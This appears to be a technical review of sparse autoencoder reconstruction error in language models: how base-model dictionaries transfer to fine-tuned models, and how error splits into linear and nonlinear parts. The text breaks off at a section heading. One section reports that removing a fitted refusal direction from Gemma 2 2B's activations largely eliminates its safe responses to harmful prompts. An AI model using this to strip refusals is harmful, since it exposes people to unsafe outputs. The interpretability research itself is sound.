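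$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x_T - \hat{x}_T \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x_T - x_S \rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A_S \cap A_T|}{|A_S \cup A_T|},$$

where $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the sets of latents active in the source and the target. The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, this means that the two had between about 18 and 67 of them in common. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes which features are active and does not require new representations.

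The explained ratio can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't compare the target model's error with the source model's. Take two activations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, so that the squared distance between them is 0.2. If the target's squared error is 0.1, the explained ratio is 0.5. Suppose the source's squared error is also 0.1. If the two errors are the same vector, the dictionary has captured the whole change. But the dictionary could also have returned the same reconstruction for both models, with the two errors at right angles. It would then have captured none of the change, and the explained ratio would still be 0.5.

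A low intersection ratio could mean that the model uses different features, or that the dictionary represents the target badly. Galichin and colleagues rule out the second explanation because FVU rose by only 7 to 9 points. But that figure is an average over all tokens, while the ratios describe the minority on which the models differ most. If the chat model's share of the rise, about 2.5 points, fell entirely on 15% of tokens with typical variance, FVU on those tokens would rise by about 17 points. The FVU figures also come from chat text, while the ratios come from SlimPajama. Measuring FVU on the selected tokens alone would show which explanation is right. It would also help to know how often the active latents change between two similar inputs to the same model, since Chopra's experiments showed that latents can change a lot when the activation changes little.

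### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues have stronger evidence from a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues computed this direction by taking the chat model's average layer-15 activation on harmful instructions, just before the response begins, and subtracting the average on harmless ones. They then ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more active they were on harmful instructions, and fitted the refusal direction as a sum of the top latents with nonnegative weights.

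The fitted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction using 64 latents chosen from the chat model's activations, and 0.34 using 64 chosen from the base model's activations. The two sets shared only five latents.

The direction fitted from the chat model's latents still controlled the chat model's behaviour. Removing it from the model's activations reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 1.0 to about 0.1, as did removing the true direction. Adding the fitted direction on 100 harmless prompts made the model refuse about half the time. The direction fitted from the base model's latents had much weaker effects. Removing it reduced the share of safe responses only to about 0.7, and adding it made the model refuse less than 5% of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that refusal uses latents the dictionary already had, and that the chat model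 activates them on inputs where the base model mostly does not.

It does not show that refusal uses nothing else. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could lie in latents outside the top 64, in latents that are less active on harmful prompts, or in the reconstruction error. Anyone with the activations could measure how much lies in the error, because every activation is its reconstruction plus its error, and averages preserve sums. With bars for averages over harmful ($h$) and harmless ($b$) prompts, the refusal direction is exactly

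$$r = (\bar{\hat{x}}_h - \bar{\hat{x}}_b) + (\bar{e}_h - \bar{e}_b).$$

If the second term were large in the chat model and much smaller in the base model, that would mean fine-tuning had put part of the refusal mechanism where the dictionary can't represent it. Galichin and colleagues do not report this split.

Together, their results show that a base dictionary can capture most of the variance in these chat models, and that changes in old latents explain a substantial part of at least one new behaviour. The results are not enough to show that fine-tuning added no features. They themselves call feature drift a more complete but not exhaustive account.

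### Earlier transfer tests

Much of this work builds on tests that Kissane and colleagues published in 2024. They spliced a base dictionary into the chat version of Mistral-7B at layer 16 and measured the loss on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, a pretraining corpus. The loss was nearly the same as with a dictionary trained on the chat model, although the base dictionary used more latents. Results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B were similar. These figures exclude the few activations with outlier norms. On responses that the chat model wrote to about 50 instructions, both dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately than on the Pile. Since this was true even of the dictionary trained on the chat model, the unfamiliar text must explain at least some of the added error.

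Sparse autoencoders failed to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which differ far more between these two versions than in other pairs. They tested only one middle layer per model, so they could not tell whether transfer also varies by depth.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended the tests to models fine-tuned for particular subjects: MetaMath for mathematics and a version of Gemma 2B for Python code. Taras Kutsyk and colleagues ran about 256,000 tokens of each dictionary's original training text through both the base model and its fine-tuned version. This let them measure how fine-tuning the model changed the error on pretraining text, which Galichin and colleagues had not measured.

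| Model | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Rise in loss when spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (source) | 0.68 | 83.4 | 0.15 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B (target) | 0.58 | 90.2 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B (source) | 0.97 | 53.6 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B for Python (target) | −10.27 | 84.7 | 4.21 |

On Mistral, FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42, even though the dictionary used more latents on the target, which should have lowered FVU. This increase is much larger than the 2 to 3 points in Galichin and colleagues' chat models. The rise in loss hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at loss would have concluded that the dictionary transferred almost perfectly.

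*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reports the same disagreement on text written by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base dictionaries were almost as good as ones trained on the chat model when measured by loss, but compared less well when measured by FVU. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing these new features would raise FVU but not loss. However, the pruning results show that FVU can also rise without any new features. If Lieberum and colleagues are right, loss is a bad way to look for new features.

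Loss is also hard to compare between models. *Llama Scope* reports that splicing in the same dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned one, with the same number of active latents. It warns that the smaller increase need not mean a better fit, because the downstream task may just be more robust to reconstruction errors.

### What a negative value means

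Explained variance is negative when a dictionary does worse than always returning the mean activation. For the Python version of Gemma 2B, the square root of the FVU is about 3.4, so the typical error was 3.4 times the typical distance between an activation and the mean. Since the activations were typically only one such distance from the mean, the reconstructions must typically have been at least 2.4 times that distance from it. With reconstructions that far off, we can learn almost nothing from the total error about whether the Python model had new features.

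*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder failure in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Ordinary fine-tuning of its image encoder raised a frozen dictionary's FVU from 0.22 to 1.28. With the usual definition of FVU, this is worse than returning the mean. The paper describes it as worse than returning a vector of zeros, but a zero vector has an FVU of 1 plus the squared length of the mean divided by the variance, which may well be more than 1.28.

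Their experiments also include the opposite problem, where FVU stays roughly level while the latents change. When they penalised changes to the image representations during fine-tuning, FVU rose only to 0.23, but the fine-tuned model kept just 67% of the original model's dictionary features.

### Why a new component barely changes the length

Suppose the source's error on a token has length 10, and fine-tuning adds a component of length 2 at right angles to it. Perpendicular parts add in quadrature, so the new length is

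$$\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2} = \sqrt{104} \approx 10.2.$$

The error is 2% longer. Its squared length, which FVU uses, is 4% larger, so an FVU of 0.300 would become 0.312. We should also expect unrelated directions to be nearly at right angles, because two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

If the added component points along the old error instead, the length becomes 12 and the squared length rises by 44%, eleven times as much. Comparing sizes therefore makes an amplified gap look far more important than an equally strong new direction, even though most researchers are looking for the new direction.

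Averaging over tokens makes the problem worse. If the new feature is active on 1% of tokens, the FVU goes from 0.300 to 0.30012. A slight change in the number of active latents, or in the variance of the activations, could easily hide a difference that small.

By the same arithmetic, a modest rise in FVU can come from a fairly large added vector. Suppose the FVU goes from 0.200 to 0.225, a rise like the one Galichin and colleagues attribute to the chat model. If a perpendicular component on every token caused all of it, that component's length would be $\sqrt{0.025/0.200} \approx 35\%$ of the original error's length. A rise of a few points could therefore contain something new, but the rise alone doesn't establish this, since mild pruning can have an effect of similar size.

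### The length of the excess error

Subtracting one error from the other before measuring the length of the difference avoids the quadrature problem. In the example, the excess error has length 2, however long the original error was. Morelli and colleagues add the squared length of the excess error to the training objective during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards changes that the dictionary can express.

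The length of the excess error also needs a baseline, because ordinary dark matter changes during fine-tuning. If an error of length 10 turns by about 11 degrees and keeps its length, the excess error again has a length of about 2, even though there is no new component.

Some turning is unavoidable, because full fine-tuning shifts almost every activation a little and the dictionary can't follow every shift. As long as the same latents stay active, the reconstruction can move only along their directions. With 100 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, it can match on average about 4% of the squared length of a shift in a random direction, and the remaining 96% goes into the error. Real shifts are not random, and new latents can become active, so the share that goes into the error should be lower, but a researcher can't assume that it is close to zero.

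Changing the input moves the error too, without any fine-tuning. If someone edits a word early in a passage, the source model's activations on later tokens shift, and so do their errors. These shifts can serve as the baseline. For each pair of activations, the share of the change that the dictionary misses is

$$m = \frac{\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}.$$

A researcher can compute the share $m$ between the source and target models on the same tokens. They can then compute it between original and edited passages in the source model alone, choosing edits that move the activations about as far as fine-tuning did. If the two shares are similar, the excess error is no larger than expected for a shift of that size. A clearly higher share for fine-tuning means the dictionary covers these changes less well than it covers ordinary variation, though the cause could still be a misfiring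 encoder or an amplified gap.

This measure would also fix the problem with the explained ratio. In the earlier example, the explained ratio was 0.5 whether the dictionary had captured all of the change or none of it, but $m$ would be 0 if it had captured all of the change and 1 if it had captured none.

### When the fine-tuned model has less error

Fine-tuning can also make activations easier to reconstruct. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They then trained two sets of Gemma Scope dictionaries further on a collection of such texts, one on the base model's activations and the other on the detector's. Across four layers, the base model's dictionaries had an FVU of 11% to 15%, compared with 3% to 5% for the detector's. The detector's dictionaries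 also used fewer latents per token. At layer 22, they used about 7, compared with 74 for the base model's.

The detector's dictionaries had lower error, but their latents were worse for recognising AI text from unfamiliar sources. Dugan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latents and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random AI text above a random human one. On a test set unlike the training data, classifiers scored 95.9% with the base model's latents and 83.1% with the detector's. On familiar text, the detector's latents did slightly better, with 99.5% against 97.8%. The dictionaries probably did not cause the poor result, because the detector itself scored only 85.6% on the unfamiliar test set. They seem to have reproduced the detector's activations faithfully, including whatever made it generalise badly.

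Reconstruction can be a weak guide to usefulness even when the model stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained dictionaries with ones whose directions are frozen at random values. In one comparison, freezing the directions lowered explained variance from 0.805 to 0.268, but the scores of classifiers that used only the single best latent fell much less, from 0.766 to 0.709.

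Dugan and colleagues retrained their dictionaries for each model, so they did not test transfer. Their results do show that training a model to make a yes-or-no decision can greatly simplify its activations. In a transfer test, a change like that could reduce a frozen dictionary's error on old features while new directions added error. The two effects could cancel, leaving the FVU unchanged.

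## Error that a linear map can predict and error that it cannot

The length of an error doesn't reveal its cause, so it helps to split the error into parts. The best-developed method for this comes from Engels and colleagues, who studied unmodified models and applied each dictionary only to its own source model. They found that a linear function of the activation predicts a large part of the dictionary's error. They interpret the predictable part mainly as features that the dictionary has not yet learned, and the rest mainly as mistakes that the dictionary itself introduces. The measurement is fairly solid, but the interpretation is less certain, and the method's usefulness on a fine-tuned model would depend on that interpretation.

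### Two regressions

Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and kept only the tokens after position 200, because dictionaries reconstruct earlier tokens more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on a random 150,000 of these and computed the scores on the other 97,000. The 329 dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and from Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B.

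One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_i \big(a^\top x_i - \lVert e_i \rVert^2\big)^2.$$

Here $a$ is a single direction. The regressions also include a constant term, which the formulas omit. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains. It ranged from 70% to 95%. On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's length better than four simpler measures did: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's own prediction loss. The exception was the first few layers, where token identity did better.

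The other regression predicts the error vector itself, using a square matrix $B$:

$$B^* = \arg\min_{B} \sum_i \lVert B x_i - e_i \rVert^2.$$

Its $R^2$, averaged over the coordinates of the error, ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The fitted matrix defines the two parts of the error:

$$e_{\text{lin}} = B^* x, \qquad e_{\text{non}} = e - B^* x.$$

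Adding the linear error back to the reconstruction and measuring what is still missing gives the nonlinear FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{non}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x} + B^* x\big).$$

If the error averages zero, the nonlinear FVU equals the ordinary FVU times the share of the error's variance that the linear map fails to predict. For example, if a dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 and the map predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15.

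Engels and colleagues summarise the vector result by saying that about half of the error is linearly predictable. That figure is rough. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that an $R^2$ averaged over coordinates is not the share of the error's total variance that the map predicts. Suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one coordinate, of which the map predicts 20%, and a variance of 1 in another, of which it predicts 80%. The average $R^2$ is 50%, but the map predicts only 26% of the total variance.

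The random split is another reason for caution, because it almost certainly put tokens from the same passage in both the fitting set and the scoring set. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the map has 3,584 coefficients for each coordinate of the error. With only 300 passages, some of those coefficients may reflect particular passages. Holding out whole passages would show how much this matters.

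### Wider dictionaries fail on the same tokens

The main tests of dictionary width used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where Gemma Scope offers the most dictionaries. At both layers, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries widened with the same number of active latents. Nearly all of the reduction in error came from the linear part. At other layers, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

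For the layer-20 dictionaries, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for total FVU as $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, which puts the nonlinear FVU at about 0.155. If it stays there, the rest of the curve is roughly as follows.

| Latents | Total FVU | Linear part | Linear share of the error |
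|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 29% |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.03 | 17% |

This explains why $R^2$ falls with width even though the nonlinear error does not grow. The last row is an extrapolation. Engels and colleagues infer from it that some linear error would remain even in an extremely wide dictionary, but that depends on both the curve and the constant holding far beyond the measured widths.

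A dominant direction can make the nonlinear FVU look small, as it does the ordinary FVU. In the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside this direction was about 2.1 times the total FVU, though they did not repeat the linear split. The $R^2$ for the error vector is less prone to this problem because it compares each coordinate of the error only with that coordinate's own variance.

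Engels and colleagues also asked whether a small dictionary's errors predict a larger one's. They fitted a single number $c$ to the squared lengths of the two errors on each token,

$$\lVert e^{(2)} \rVert^2 \approx c\, \lVert e^{(1)} \rVert^2,$$

for pairs of layer-20 dictionaries with about 60 active latents. The fit was good, and it weakened only gradually as the two dictionaries grew further apart in size. Larger dictionaries therefore mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers plotted the two parts separately for a sample of tokens, the linear error shrank with width and the nonlinear error stayed about the same length on each token. Knowing the nonlinear error's length also helped a little in predicting the larger dictionary's error, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

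### Three sources of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what a model represents consists of sparse features with fixed directions. They write the activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x),$$

where $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. The dense component is anything that has no such description, such as noise or a feature that does not correspond to a direction. Suppose the dictionary learns the $m$ most common features, with slightly wrong directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Its error then has three parts:

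$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{features not learned}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

A linear map should recover the features that the dictionary has not learned if their directions are nearly perpendicular to the learned ones, because it can project the activation onto the missing directions. In the earlier example with four coordinates, the error without a misfire is always $(0, 0, x_3, x_4)$, which is a linear function of the activation, so $R^2$ would be 100%.

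Engels and colleagues call the last part introduced error, because the dictionary creates it while representing features it already has. It depends on which latents pass their thresholds or are in the top $k$. In the misfire example, a tiny change in the activation removed a third of the reconstruction, and a linear function cannot change that abruptly. The researchers assume that none of the introduced error is linearly predictable.

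The dense component could be part of either the linear or the nonlinear error. If it occupies its own subspace, a linear map can recover it as easily as a missing feature. Engels and colleagues therefore expect the linear error to contain most of the dense component as well as the missing features. This means that some of a large linear error may be noise rather than features that a bigger dictionary could learn.

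The model also explains why the length of the error is so predictable. When feature directions are perpendicular, the squared length of their sum is $\sum_i w_i^2$, while a linear function of the activation can return any weighted sum $\sum_i b_i w_i$. If each feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$, then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and setting $b_i = s_i$ predicts the squared length exactly. If strengths vary, the best weights are $b_i = \mathbb{E}[w_i^2]/\mathbb{E}[w_i]$ and the prediction is approximate. The paper reports a correlation of 0.73 for strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, but this is an arithmetic slip, and its formula gives $6/\sqrt{44}$, or about 0.90. Sparse features with variable strengths can therefore still produce an error whose length is highly predictable.

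### What the regression separates

A linear map can reproduce the activation exactly, by leaving it unchanged. The best linear prediction of the error is therefore the activation minus the best linear prediction of the reconstruction. With $A$ for the best linear map from $x$ to $\hat{x}$, the nonlinear error is

$$e_{\text{non}} = (x - \hat{x}) - (x - Ax) = Ax - \hat{x}.$$

The nonlinear error is the difference between the dictionary's reconstruction and the closest linear approximation of that reconstruction, so it measures how nonlinear the dictionary is on the given text. A low nonlinear FVU does not show that a dictionary is good, because a dictionary that returned the same vector for every token would have no nonlinear error, and neither would a projection onto a few principal components.

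The formula also shows that a dictionary can have nonlinear error even if it finds its $m$ features perfectly and leaves out the rest. Its reconstruction is the sum of the learned features, and if the model has more features than dimensions, that sum is generally not a linear function of the activation. Some of the missing features overlap with the learned ones, so no linear map can separate the two groups exactly.

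Engels and colleagues encountered this problem in a test on artificial data. They built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and simulated a dictionary by masking some of the directions. The test had no noise and no introduced error, so on their account the reconstruction plus the linear error should have explained the same share of variance however many directions they masked. Instead, the explained variance followed a parabola, with its lowest point in the middle of the masking range.

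A short calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the unmasked features carry a share $p$ of the variance, and both groups spread evenly over all dimensions, as large numbers of random directions tend to. The best linear guess for the missing part is then $(1-p)x$, which leaves $p(1-p)$ of the variance unexplained. This is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1, and peaks at 25% when $p$ is 0.5. In this setting, the $R^2$ for the error vector equals the FVU. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.31 would have an $R^2$ of 31% and a nonlinear FVU of 0.21, just because its features overlap.

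The real layer-20 dictionary of that quality had an $R^2$ of about 50% and a nonlinear FVU of about 0.155. Its missing features must be easier to separate from the learned ones than random directions would be, which is a point in favour of Engels and colleagues. But the right baseline for $R^2$ is well above zero, and at least some of the nonlinear error could come from overlap rather than from a fault in the dictionary.

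### A test with known noise

Engels and colleagues respond that random directions are a poor model of real activations, and they cite other work that reached the same conclusion. For a more realistic test, they treated a layer-20 dictionary's reconstructions as activations. These reconstructions are sparse sums of known directions, with realistic strengths and combinations. They passed the reconstructions through the same dictionary again and masked latents to imitate features it had not learned. They also added Gaussian noise to the dictionary's input to imitate the dense component, and to its output to imitate introduced error.

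They then estimated both kinds of noise from the regression alone. They used the nonlinear FVU to estimate the introduced error. To estimate the dense component, they used the gap between the nonlinear FVU and the level that the ordinary FVU approaches when no latents are masked. The correlations between the real and estimated amounts were as follows.

| | Estimated dense component | Estimated introduced error |
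|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

These results are good for the method, with two qualifications. The noise added to the output was independent of the activation, so no regression could have predicted it. The correlation of 0.90 shows that the method can measure such noise, but not that a real dictionary's errors behave like it. The test also used features that a dictionary had already learned. Nobody knows whether the features that dictionaries miss are arranged in the same way or overlap more, like the random directions on which the method failed. The 0.14 in the table suggests that a little of the dense component may end up in the nonlinear error, a smaller concern that Engels and colleagues raise themselves.

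### Comparing the two parts directly

If the linear error consists largely of missing features, a new dictionary should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error of the same layer-20 dictionary, using about 100 million tokens for each. The SAE trained on linear error had the lower FVU, 0.54 against 0.59. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. For this test, Llama 3.1 70B described each of 1,000 random latents from its most activating examples, then used only the description to predict whether the latent would be active on other text.

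The length of the linear error was also more predictable from the activation than the length of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues take this as a sign that the nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of the model's features.

All three differences point in the expected direction, but they are less informative than they seem. If the activation $x$ is a sparse sum of features $w_i y_i$, then the linear error $B^*x$ is a sparse sum of $w_i B^* y_i$, with the same strengths $w_i$. This is true of any matrix, including one that lets through traces of features the dictionary already has. A new SAE would therefore find sparse structure in the linear error whether or not that error contained missing features. Given this advantage, a gap of 5 points is small. The SAE trained on nonlinear error still explained 41% of its variance, so dictionaries can capture part of the nonlinear error too.

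Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. Each reduced the damage to next-token prediction about in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear error. Because $\hat{x} + e_{\text{non}} = Ax$, adding back the nonlinear error amounts to replacing the dictionary with a linear approximation of it. This replacement improves prediction, which shows that the dictionary's nonlinear behaviour does damage downstream, so the nonlinear error matters even if it is only an artefact.

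It is less clear what information each part carries. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, examined how Gemma 2 2B matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the reconstruction errors from the residual stream damaged the circuit for this task far more than removing them from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. A reader asked which part of the error was responsible, because if it was only the nonlinear part, the errors might only keep the input to later layers looking normal. The researchers had not tested this, but replied that inserting errors from a prompt with the opposite answer pushed the model towards that answer, which suggests that the errors contain information specific to the prompt. Repeating the experiment with each part separately would be a much better test of what each contains than the differences in FVU.

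### Where introduced error might come from

An encoder selects latents in a single step and sometimes selects poor ones. If this were the main source of nonlinear error, a better selection method should reduce that error. Engels and colleagues kept the layer-20 dictionaries' directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that selects the same number of latents but adds them one at a time to improve the fit. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but nonlinear FVU barely changed.

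This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that nonlinear error comes mostly from the encoder. The improvement came from a reduction in linear error, perhaps because the new method corrected latent activations that were too weak. The formula for nonlinear error suggests why that error changed so little. Any method that picks a few latents for each token is a nonlinear function of the activation, so a better method can replace one nonlinear function with another and leave the total nonlinear error about the same.

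The fault could also lie in the learned directions. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) predicted a dictionary's error from its own latents instead of from the activation. On OpenLLaMA-3B, this correction reduced the error by 23.4%. Terms linear in the latents made up 95.5% of the correction, and interactions between pairs of latents made up the rest. The linear terms are not linear in the activation, because the latents are a nonlinear function of it. The dictionary's decoder is also linear in the latents, so most of the correction amounts to refitting the decoder. Some of that refitting may have been necessary only because the comparison limited the dictionary to its 250 strongest latents on each token. The result is compatible with introduced error that comes from slightly wrong directions, but it doesn't test the split that Engels and colleagues propose.

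### Shrinkage

Linear error can arise without any missing features, because some dictionaries systematically make latent activations too small. If a reconstruction had the same direction as the activation but were 10% shorter, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. This would be introduced error that is fully linear, contrary to the assumption in the three-part model. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations.

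They reply that if the map were only undoing shrinkage, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was about 0.5, so only about a quarter of a prediction's squared length lies along the activation. Shrinkage of the whole vector therefore can't be the main explanation.

The 10% shortfall is weak evidence of shrinkage, because a dictionary that leaves out some features will return a shorter vector even if it gets every other strength right. If the missing part is perpendicular to the rest and makes up 19% of the original vector's squared length, the reconstruction is 10% shorter. *Resurrecting the Salmon* avoids this problem by measuring shrinkage with the scaling factor that, when applied to the reconstruction, most reduces the error. For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, this factor was close to 1, so there was little shrinkage.

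### Whether the dense component is noise

Engels and colleagues leave open what the dense component contains. One possibility is noise, which SAEs are very bad at learning. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random Gaussian data as a control, and Shi and colleagues report that the error scaled with width with an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. With an exponent of −0.04, making a dictionary ten times as wide reduces error by only 9%. A noisy component would therefore look like an error floor at any practical width.

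Another possibility is that the dense component consists of meaningful features active on a large share of tokens. Engels (2025) proposes this in a master's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, for the parts of the activation that dictionaries capture badly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that such features exist. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied latents active on more than a tenth of tokens. They removed the subspace these latents span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect. If dense latents were only a by-product of training, they should have appeared again.

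Sun and colleagues could also explain many of these latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence or paragraph, some follow parts of speech, and one pair helps to control how confident the model's predictions are. A model could plausibly need all of these on almost every token. But a dictionary did learn these latents, so it is still a guess that the dense part of the error contains more of the same kind.

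The evidence for a dense component in the error depends heavily on extrapolation. The dense component is the 0.03 of linear error that remains with unlimited latents in the table of widths above. Engels and colleagues assume that a wide enough dictionary would learn every sparse feature, so any remaining linear error must be dense.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how that assumption could fail. Some features have more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. If such a feature is common, an SAE can keep reducing its loss by using more and more latents to cover small sections of it, instead of using them for rarer features. In the paper's model, feature $i$ has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each feature falls as $k^{-\beta}$ when the SAE uses $k$ latents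 for it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that an SAE with $N$ latents discovers grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation with a single multi-dimensional feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

If real dictionaries behaved like this, ordinary missing features would stay in the error for much longer than the fitted curve suggests, and the regression would count them as part of the dense component. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When the points on their artificial circles and spheres also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding latents early. If real features vary in strength like this, the problem may not arise.

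### Learning some of the linear error

The clearest evidence that linear error contains learnable features comes from changing the text a dictionary is trained on. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained dictionaries on layer-20 activations of Gemma 2 from 195,000 clinical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They then repeated the regressions on Gemma 2 9B and compared their dictionaries with the general-purpose Gemma Scope ones. The medical dictionaries explained more of the variance, and the length and direction of their errors were less predictable from the activation.

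This is what should happen if the medical dictionaries learned features that the general ones left in the linear error. The latents also fit that explanation. The interpretable medical latents included ones for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the catalase test for bacteria. The Gemma Scope latents that the paper lists for comparison include ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

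A lower $R^2$ alone would have been weaker evidence. In the calculation with random directions, $R^2$ equals the FVU, so reducing a dictionary's error would also make that error less predictable. The change in nonlinear error is harder to explain. The paper reports a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries, even though their total error was smaller. If both results are right, the linear error must have fallen by more than the total did. The three-part model can accommodate this if each newly learned feature adds some introduced error. But Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant when wider dictionaries learned more features, so the two studies do not fully agree. The wording of the medical result is ambiguous, though, and may mean that nonlinear error made up a higher share of the remaining error.

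The medical results also mean that a general-purpose dictionary can leave a lot of linear error on specialised text even when the model has not changed. Linear error in a fine-tuned model therefore may not come from the fine-tuning.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a more direct way to find out what a dictionary has missed in a particular domain. The method keeps the general dictionary frozen and trains a second SAE to reproduce its errors on text from that domain. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. Each latent in the second SAE is therefore a candidate for a specific missing feature, and a researcher can read the text on which it is active, which is not possible with an $R^2$.

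## Applying the linear test before and after fine-tuning

The linear split could help identify the cause of excess error, because a linear map fitted on the source model still predicts the error from some causes but not others. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Resurrecting the Salmon* made a similar comparison but kept the model fixed and changed the dictionary. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* studied fine-tuned Pythia models. It divided their activations into reconstruction and error, and trained detectors on each to tell whether a document had been in the fine-tuning data. Detection was weaker on the reconstruction, and the error contained much of the signal missing from it. Reconstruction error can therefore carry traces of fine-tuning, but a detector's success does not show whether those traces are missing features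 or misfires. The predictions in this section come from algebra and simple examples, and real models may not follow them.

### Fitting the map twice

The researcher runs both models on the same passages and holds out some whole passages for scoring. On the rest, one regression predicts the source's errors from its activations and gives a matrix $B_S$, the unchanged map. Another does the same for the target and gives $B_T$, the refitted map. The researcher then uses each map to predict the target's errors on the held-out passages.

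If fine-tuning only shifted the average error, keeping the constant term fixed would make the unchanged map look worse than it is. It is better to subtract each model's own averages first and report the shift separately. Chopra also subtracted the average before analysing how fine-tuning had changed the activations. $R^2$ should be the share of the error's total variance that a map predicts, not an average over coordinates.

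With the averages removed, the two fits have an exact relationship on the tokens used for refitting:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_T - B_S x_T\rVert^2}_{\text{left by the unchanged map}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_T - B_T x_T\rVert^2}_{\text{left by the refitted map}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert (B_T - B_S)\,x_T\rVert^2}_{\text{gain from refitting}}.$$

This holds because the residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the activation, though it is only approximate on held-out passages. Dividing the middle term by the variance of the target's activations gives the target's nonlinear FVU. The vector $(B_T - B_S)\,x_T$ is the newly predicted error, the part that only the refitted map accounts for, and its direction matters as much as its size.

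### What each cause should do

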